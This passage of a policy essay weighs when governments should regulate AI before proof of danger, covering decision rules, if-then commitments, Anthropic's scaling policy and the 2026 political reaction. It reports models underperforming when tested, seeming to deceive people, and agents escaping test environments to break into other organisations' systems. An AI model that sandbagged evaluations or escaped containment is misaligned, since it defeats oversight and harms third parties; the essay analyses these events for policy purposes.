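| The danger is not real | 1 − p | c | 0 |
| The danger is real and a usable warning comes | pq | c + (1 − m)D | c + (1 − m)D |
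| The danger is real and no usable warning comes | p(1 − q) | c + (1 − m)D | D |

Both choices cost the same if a warning comes, so the decision depends on the other two cases. Acting now wastes c if the danger is not real, and saves mD − c if it is real and arrives unannounced. Acting is therefore better when p(1 − q)(mD − c) is greater than (1 − p)c. Moving every term with c in it to the right gives:

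p(1 − q)mD > c(1 − pq)

The left side is the average damage that the government would prevent by acting now but not by waiting. The right side is the average extra cost of acting now, since a government that waits pays for the policy only with probability pq.

In an invented example, p is 5%, D is 1,000, m is one half and c is 10. If the chance of a usable warning, q, is 0.9, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 9.55, so the government should wait. If q is 0.3, the left side is 17.5 and the right side is 9.85, so the government should act. The two sides are equal when q is about 0.61. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI.

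The danger has a 5% chance of being real in both examples, so that chance alone can't settle whether to act. The policy's cost also matters. If it were 1 instead of 10, acting before proof would still be better even with a 90% chance of a warning, by 2.5 to about 0.96. A testing requirement can therefore make sense on evidence that would not justify a halt to training.

It is easy to overestimate q. Somebody has to notice the warning, enough people have to agree on what it means, and the government has to respond before the damage occurs. If each step has an 80% chance, q is only about 0.51, and the government in the example should act now. People who are confident that we would see a catastrophe coming may have considered only the first step.

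A government can also pay to raise q. When q is 0.3, its best choice is to act now, at an average cost of 35, including the damage that the policy fails to prevent. If better monitoring raised q to 0.9, the government could wait instead, at an average cost of about 28. Monitoring would then be worth up to about 7 units, even though it prevents no damage itself, which strengthens the case for disclosure rules.

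### What the rule leaves out

In the model, warnings come only when the danger is real. Actual governments also get false alarms, so a government that waited would sometimes adopt a policy it didn't need. If there were a 20% chance of a false alarm when the danger wasn't real, the tipping point would rise from 0.61 to about 0.69, which slightly favours acting now. But false alarms may do more harm by leading officials to ignore the next warning.

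A policy's timing could also change how well it works. If officials used the wait to learn how to remove 70% of the damage instead of half, the tipping point would fall to about 0.43. If a late policy removed only 30% because dangerous models had already spread, acting now would be better however likely the warning was.

Some rules are hard to repeal, so the government may keep paying for them long after it learns that the danger was imaginary, and c has to include those later payments. It also has to include any benefits of AI that the policy delays or prevents. These are probably small for a reporting requirement, but they could make up most of c for a halt to training, since a more capable model might have helped to cure diseases.

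The value of p is also uncertain, but the rule only requires knowing whether p is above a threshold. In the example, that threshold is about 2.8% if q is 0.3 and about 17% if q is 0.9. Expert estimates of the chance of extinction from AI fall on both sides of such thresholds, so the objection that nobody can estimate that chance reliably still matters for expensive policies.

Tokson (2024), a law professor, answers this complaint in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* by breaking the estimate of extinction risk into three parts. Somebody has to build AI more capable than people, the AI has to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and it has to cause extinction. Tokson finds precedents for each part. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, AI systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.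 Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of the overall risk.

The precedents are a good reason not to treat the probability as zero. But multiplying the probabilities of the three parts magnifies disagreement about them. Someone who puts each part at 50% gets 12.5%, while someone who puts each at 10% gets 0.1%. The chess and invasive species precedents don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

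### Which mistake is easier to undo

Economists have studied the value of waiting for information since at least Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a dam would be worth 30 to a region, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 50 or nothing, with equal chances. If the region must decide now, it should build, because the valley is worth only 25 on average. If it can wait until it knows the valley's value, it can keep the valley when it is worth 50 and build when it is worth nothing, for an average of 40. Waiting is therefore worth 10 more than building at once, minus whatever the delay costs. Economists call this extra 10 an option value, and it arises because nobody can restore the valley after flooding it.

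Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, and both sides of the argument about AI regulation can appeal to it. An opponent can point out that a legislature that hasn't passed a law can still pass one next year. A supporter can reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Extinction is the hardest outcome to reverse, but policies also differ in how easily they can be undone. A reporting rule that expires after three years is easy to undo. A halt to training is harder to classify, because a government can lift it but can't recover the lost years, and a rival country may have moved ahead in the meantime.

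David Collingridge described a related problem, the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Waiting can therefore make harm harder to prevent even if the evidence improves, because a clear warning may come too late to act on. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

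Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, take a similar view of AI that could transform society. They argue that governments should now build the capacity to govern it, and that optimists and pessimists alike should agree if they think such AI is possible. In terms of the model, officials who already know how to test AI systems and have the legal power to intervene can use warnings that would otherwise come too late. This seems right, though an agency can misuse this capacity, and it does nothing about a danger that gives no warning.

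The prospect of learning more isn't always a reason to wait. *Should we beware of the Precautionary Principle?* (Gollier, 2001) argues that early precaution conflicts with the intuition that one should learn more before acting. But *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expected scientific progress can justify earlier prevention, depending on people's attitudes to risk. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) identifies conditions under which precaution is economically efficient and explains why a competitive economy is unlikely to produce it on its own.

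### Letting a technology spread slowly

A government can allow a technology in some sectors and not others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. Output from the new technology grows faster, but the technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harmed learning.

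Nobody in the model knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. Suppose that society begins by putting the chance at 50%, and that a disaster, if one is coming, takes ten years on average to arrive. After ten quiet years the estimate should fall to about 27%, and after twenty to about 12%. (These figures are an illustration of the method.)

A sector should adopt a new technology when the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt first. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

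Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly if a disaster would do great damage. Greater capabilities make misuse more harmful, and when the benefits grow quickly for many years, a short delay loses only a small part of their total value. Without regulation, companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, it may do better to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

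This is a useful argument against assuming that a very beneficial technology needs a quick launch, but it depends on how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people discover AI's faults mainly by using it, slow adoption also slows learning, and the case for delay is weaker.

Years without serious harm from weak AI systems would also be little evidence about superintelligence. A model of how schools and banks adopt AI leaves out what happens inside the companies that develop it. A laboratory could lose control of a system that no other sector had adopted. The analysis therefore applies better to disinformation or job losses than to existential risk.

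### What a 1% risk of extinction could justify

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), puts a dollar value on precaution. Jones begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

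The amount to spend also depends on how much risk money can remove. Jones's main calculation assumes that:

- there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years if nobody spends anything to reduce it;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $13,400 per American, every year for ten years. This would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share would fall to 8.3% if the initial risk were 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk. It would rise to 29.5% if we also counted just one future generation as large as the present population.

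Jones then ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them.

Ten years from now, the remaining life of an average American would be worth about 120 years of income, after allowing for age and a small discount for delay. Halving a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's income (120 × 0.01 × 0.5). Multiplying this by the ten years of spending and by one half, the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, gives 3. By this approximation, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the initial risk were 0.1%, it would buy only 30 cents' worth, and people who cared only about themselves should spend nothing.

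No data support the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones varies this share evenly from 0% to 99% in the simulations, which amounts to assuming that spending works rather well on average. It is also hard to see how anyone could usefully spend 15.8% of American GDP, more than $4 trillion a year, on AI safety. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The more reliable conclusion is that someone who cares nothing for future generations could still want to spend a lot if the risk is near 1% and money can reduce it.

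Jones also leaves out waiting for a warning, which is equivalent to setting q at zero in the earlier rule. A government that expected a reliable warning would therefore spend less at first.

The calculation assumes that AI will be developed, so it leaves out the benefits that would be lost by halting development. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) weighs such benefits against the risk for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption would accept a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for that growth. The acceptable risk drops to 2% or below for people whose value for extra consumption falls faster as they grow richer, because they would rather live longer than consume more.

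But if AI also cured cancer and heart disease and so halved the death rate, even these more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%. Jones reasons that it makes no difference to a person whether cancer or AI kills them. That may be true for one person, but cancer leaves other people alive, and anyone who cares about humanity's future has reason to accept much less risk. Still, the result shows how much harm a halt could do if AI would otherwise save many lives.

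### Precaution and the worst case

When a danger is grave and its probability unknown, some people would rather not calculate, and they often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has several versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, by scientists, officials and activists, went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Applied to AI, the Rio version would prevent a legislator from rejecting a cost-effective safety rule merely because nobody has died yet. The Wingspread version would require developers to show that a model is safe.

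In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. A halt to AI development might delay a medicine or give the lead to a less careful country. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both the development and the halt. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they notice losses more than forgone benefits and trust nature more than new technology.

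Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation, and he compares precaution to insurance, so he does not conclude that governments should wait for proof. His objection has little force against the Rio version, which calls for cost-effective measures, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective already requires considering its downsides. His objection also does not show that the risks on each side are equal. Delaying a medicine could lead to millions of deaths, but humanity would survive.

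Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. In the earlier example, the worst outcome is 510 after acting (10 for the policy plus 500 for the remaining damage) and 1,000 after waiting. Someone using maximin would therefore act, without needing to know p or q.

Maximin ignores how likely the danger is. The same person would pay 499 for the policy even if the danger had a one-in-a-million chance of being real, because a worst-case loss of 999 is still less than one of 1,000. Tokson avoids this by reserving maximin for catastrophic risks that are more than trivial, but then somebody has to judge the probability.

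Maximin has another problem with extinction. A policy could halve the damage from a cyberattack, but extinction can't be partial, so a policy against it can only make it less likely. If extinction remains possible under the policy, the worst case after acting is extinction plus the cost of the policy, which is slightly worse than extinction alone. Applied literally, maximin would then favour doing nothing. The rule that uses probabilities is a better guide here, however uncertain the numbers are, because it gives the same answer whether a policy halves the damage or halves the chance of it.

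### Agreeing on the danger sign in advance

Governments and companies can also act in stages. An if-then commitment is an agreement made now to take a specific step if a specific danger sign appears. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) of a model that could guide a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Under the commitment, if tests show that a model can do this, its developer may release it only in a form that wouldn't give such help, even to a determined user. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both must not release or keep the model.

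People who disagree about the danger can still agree to this commitment. Those who think the danger is imminent expect the safeguards to start soon, and those who think it is remote expect to pay for little more than some tests. In the model, the commitment postpones most of c, and it raises q because people have already settled what counts as a warning and how to respond. According to the newsletter Transformer, researchers who favour evidence-based policy have proposed a similar plan that matches possible conditions to responses.

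Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her, acknowledged that such commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that accumulate through many small incidents. He also expected voluntary versions to give way under commercial pressure unless regulation eventually backed them.

### When the sign is missed, disputed or ignored

Tests can miss a dangerous ability. A model that fails a test may succeed when someone words the request differently, trains it further or gives it better tools, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. Karnofsky's partial remedy is a buffer, in which safeguards start when a model comes close to the dangerous ability, before anyone has shown that the model has it. Widening the buffer reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model but applies safeguards to more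 harmless ones.

Disputes over the sign have caused more trouble in practice. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either. Longer studies, like the laboratory trial with novices, were out of date by the time they finished.

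Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the policy's rewrite, gives a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade the world to act. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the next thresholds, because crossing one could oblige the company to pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. Even so, when finding a danger carries a severe penalty, the people looking for it have an incentive to conclude that it isn't there.

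Finally, everyone may recognise the sign and nobody take the promised step. Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, though with an escape clause in case competitors did not match them. It dropped the commitment in Version 3.0 of its policy, arguing that a company pausing alone would only fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry.

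Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that the change makes the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, but they prefer it to keeping a promise that the company would probably not have honoured. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also appreciates the honesty, but describes Anthropic as basically giving up on hard commitments.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes the broader accusation that AI development has continued even though models have done things that someone in 2020 might have listed as grounds for a pause, such as seeming to deceive people. This is a little unfair, because anyone choosing the signs afterwards can pick ones that have already appeared. People may also have learned that some of these signs are less alarming than they sounded. But if someone in 2020 had written a commitment to pause at these signs, developers would at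 least have had to explain why they no longer thought it applied.

Anthropic did keep the less burdensome part of its promise. Version 3.0 retained the stronger safeguards that the company had introduced for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the risk was high. Ambiguous evidence was enough for safeguards that imposed a reasonable burden but not for a pause, which is roughly what one would expect from the rule for acting or waiting.

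A law could remove one objection to the pause by binding every developer in the country, although foreign rivals would remain. It could also let outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for a pause, since they would lose nothing by finding that it had. In February 2026, Karnofsky saw no regulation close to requiring a pause. A legislature that passed such a law could still repeal it when the warning sign appeared, but only by a public vote.

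## Whether the AI warnings of 2026 produced political action

In 2026 something close to the danger signs proposed for if-then commitments appeared, but the United States had no law specifying what should follow. In July two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In September a researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Governments' responses to these events come closest so far to testing the fourth premise, that a demonstration would supply the missing political will.

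### What three theories predict

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for something that pushes a problem onto the political agenda, including crises, symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he found that symbols and experiences mostly reinforced existing concerns, and that crises mattered more in transport policy than in health policy. Birkland, another political scientist, thinks Kingdon's definition is too broad. Later researchers have tended to use the term only for a sudden, unpredictable event that displaces everything else on the agenda. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes such events as sudden, rare and harmful.

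Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. If AI follows this pattern, the July break-ins should have caused the big jump in attention, because they were sudden and did some harm. Supporters of regulation should then have used them to promote bills, though the theory doesn't imply that any of those bills will pass.

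In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how attention to a problem rises and falls. At first only specialists care. Then a crisis alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem until they realise what a solution would cost. They gradually lose interest, and the problem enters what Downs, as quoted by Cahn, called a "twilight realm" of occasional attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that governments' organisational activity peaks at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards. On this theory, a legislature that waits too long after a scare will find that the public has lost interest.

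A third theory, from Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), explains how a belief can gain credibility through repetition. Each time somebody expresses a belief, other people can recall it more easily, which makes it seem more plausible to them (the availability heuristic), and some of them express it too. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. People with little information of their own copy others who may know more, and people who care about their reputations say what seems acceptable. A striking event usually starts the process, sometimes with help from activists.

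Two endorsements can be enough to start a cascade, in which people endorse a warning whatever their own hunches are. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a warning, and each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. If the first two endorse it, a third person whose own hunch is against it counts two hunches for and one against, and endorses it too. Everyone after her does the same, so a thousand endorsements contain no more information than the first two. If the warning is false, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two people are both wrong and start a cascade.

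A cascade does not require anyone to be foolish, and it can spread a true warning in the same way as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes do good by overcoming public apathy, but they worry more about scares over minor risks and want to insulate officials from them. Their theory predicts that public reactions will be out of proportion to new evidence, so one warning may spread widely after several similar ones did not. It also predicts that people with good information of their own will be harder to sway. The theory is hard to disprove because it gives little indication beforehand of which warning will spread.

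### The July break-ins

*AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, recounts an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected the attack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. The models had left a test environment and were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. They also broke into other companies and compromised data belonging to a customer of yet another company. This case is separate from the exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, which involved a Claude model.

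The news led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. It found that, starting as early as April, several of them had broken into three organisations from environments that were supposed to be sealed.

These events reached the fourth degree of demonstration and arguably went slightly past it because they had victims, though the damage seems to have been limited. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and urged the government to act before a disaster. Based on Birkland's work, we would expect this response from a group that wants to widen an issue.

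On July 28, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, so that AI systems would build their successors without human involvement, and that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for pacing this research. The effort would make a slowdown possible but would not start one.

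Members of Congress from both parties introduced two bills in July 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, a week after Hugging Face's announcement, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. These are mostly process regulation, but the bill would also have let the government suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would have required developers to be able to slow down or shut off their systems.

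A bill as detailed as the FRONTIER Act probably took more than a week to write, so the break-ins are unlikely to have caused it, although they gave its sponsors a good moment to introduce it. The executive branch had also acted before anyone knew about the break-ins. Headlines in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter archive show that the government restricted Anthropic's model Fable in June and had lifted the restrictions by July 6.

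### A resignation in September

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and explained why in a series of posts on X. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts that he had spent three years working on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his shares in the company, and that his post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

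Other researchers had issued warnings when they left AI companies, but they reached far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's audience was therefore at least 16 times Leike's and roughly 100 times Sharma's.

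These numbers exaggerate how much the public had changed. They are counts of views, not people, and they don't all cover the same length of time. The messages also differed. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but in the passage he quotes, Leike complains that safety had come second to "shiny products", which is much milder than saying that everyone may die. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, describes Sharma's letter as laden with poetry. A plain sentence about death would probably have spread more widely than either in any year.

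Several of Coxon's former colleagues backed him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that the heads of AI companies added to the surge of attention by calling for a slowdown.

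None of this was a new demonstration of danger. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-written entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classed the resignation as a hazard because no harm had occurred. Garfinkle's *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (2026) argues that the message was old and that people had only now become scared enough to believe it.

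### Four days left in the session

Politicians reacted to the warnings within two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. One Republican wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, which Representative Ted Lieu had already pitched privately to his party's leaders.

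People who make statements like these commit themselves to very little. The House was due to meet for only four more days before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The AI vote that Speaker Mike Johnson planned for those four days concerned data centres. Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027 if they won.

Some lawmakers were not persuaded. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee because it would save other members' staff the trouble of learning about AI. Support for a committee is therefore a poor measure of how many members believed the warning.

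*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Two days earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

Kuran and Sunstein's account of reputation fits this combination of strong statements and little legislation. Once a senator of the president's own party had called extinction scary, other politicians risked less by agreeing. Agreeing did not commit them to voting for a rule that AI companies oppose, or to making time for it on the floor. But a legislature with four days left could hardly have passed a serious law on frontier AI even if every member had meant what they said.

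### An accord in three weeks

President Trump acted without Congress on September 29, three weeks after Coxon's post, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the name doesn't limit the Accord to systems that exceed human ability.

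Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that on December 3 the White House gave the companies until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The Accord is more than a gesture because it includes outside audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53. But it is voluntary, so a company that drops its commitment breaks no law. Earlier in the year, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which showed how hard such a commitment is to keep when competitors don't share it. The Accord has an advantage here because six competitors signed it together. The companies and the White House can still change the terms that will determine whether the audits find anything and whether anyone outside the companies sees the results.

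The timing is consistent with the finding that government activity peaks at or just after the peak of public concern, but it doesn't prove that the September warnings caused the Accord. According to the Center for AI Safety's archive, the White House had been working on an AI framework in August, which it decided not to publish. Public alarm may have sped up work already under way, or made six companies more willing to sign. It also seems relevant that the Accord let a president who opposed regulation respond without regulating.

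### What the midterms settled

On November 3 the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands.

AI's part in this is unclear. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The question let people name as many factors as they liked, a format that makes AI look more important, as the polls on issue priority showed. Tomorrow Together, a campaign group that backs supporters of AI and data-centre regulation, won all six races in which it spent money, but in such a lopsided year this is weak evidence that AI decided any of them.

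Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A ballot measure lets people vote on a single issue without choosing between candidates who differ on many others. Unlike the Accord, these measures are binding, but they address the risk that a model might escape human control only by slowing the construction of the computers that train it.

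Hashim expected the midterms to have a larger effect on AI than AI had on them. On the morning after the vote, he predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He thought the Democrats might have 56 senators and 261 representatives. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so four Republicans would have to join them. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which on Hashim's numbers would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The prediction therefore depends largely on Trump, and Hashim admits that nothing about him is certain.

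### Three proposals in December

By December 4, three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
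|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
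| Limits on how fast capabilities may grow | No | No | The regulator could impose them |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which describes what happened to Hugging Face. The regulator could limit the growth of capabilities, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, the prospect that had alarmed the employees who signed the July letter. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that very long, given how quickly AI improves.

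The December proposals were much stricter than July's. The first FRONTIER Act was mainly about disclosure and audits, and its sponsors wanted national standards to replace differing state rules. All three of the December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, and two would regulate what companies may release. This is the best evidence that the year changed what politicians were willing to propose. However, the stricter approach lost some support. Obernolte, the Republican who had led the first version of the FRONTIER Act, had not signed on to the revised one, and the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer.

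The bills introduced in December will also lapse when the new Congress meets in January, as all unfinished bills do. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, so the December versions are better understood as starting positions for negotiations in 2027.

In December members of Congress were also setting up groups that could outlast the public's interest. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a House caucus on AI safety, founded by two Democrats and a Republican. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. If Downs is right that interest fades once people learn the sacrifices a solution requires, such bodies matter because their members will still have the job of thinking about AI after the public stops. Opponents of a pause were already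 warning that it would hold back innovation and help China. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, doubted that Congress would ever act against companies that fund its members' campaigns.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain responded mainly by proposing an agreement to other governments. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. An agreement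 among rivals would address the fear of slowing down alone, but waiting for one delays any domestic law.

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, which since August has let the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. The investigations may still fail. Some lawyers quoted by The Next Web (2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, argue that an exemption for research excludes such tests from the law.

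The planned investigations are among the few responses in 2026 that stem from the July break-ins and could lead to a binding penalty. They are possible partly because the EU had legislated before the break-ins happened. Investigators also need a specific act by a specific company, such as the break-ins, and can't investigate a researcher's belief that everyone may die.

### A surge without a new incident

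The larger surge in concern followed a September resignation that disclosed no new incident. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) dates the moment when worries about extinction and cyberattacks "reached a boil" to that week. If people mainly needed a demonstration of the danger, the larger surge should have come in July, after models had acted against their developers' wishes, got loose without anyone noticing for days, and harmed real organisations.

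This comparison is limited because no single figure measures the reaction to both. A post has a view count, while the news about Hugging Face reached people through many articles and company statements. July also produced more than people might remember, including the employees' letter. Still, it is hard to argue that July moved the public or Congress as much as September did.

The premise therefore fails in its simple form. An incident that demonstrated part of the danger did not create the political will for a law, and a warning that demonstrated nothing new got far more attention. These events don't show what a more harmful incident would do. The victims of the July incident were companies, and few Americans could have said how it affected them. An attack that closed hospitals for a week would be closer to the disasters that Birkland studied, and it might move voters as neither the July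 incident nor the September warning did.

Unlike the break-ins, Coxon's resignation also involved a named person who had given something up and a claim that anyone could understand in one sentence. The sacrifice matters because some people suspect that the industry's warnings are self-serving. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's power, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

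This suspicion fits Coxon poorly, since he left before he owned any shares that a sales pitch could make more valuable. It could fit colleagues who stayed, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried in conversations over several months, which is hard to explain as marketing. The warnings evidently did not frighten off investors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors may have thought the warnings were hype, or believed them and expected to make money first.

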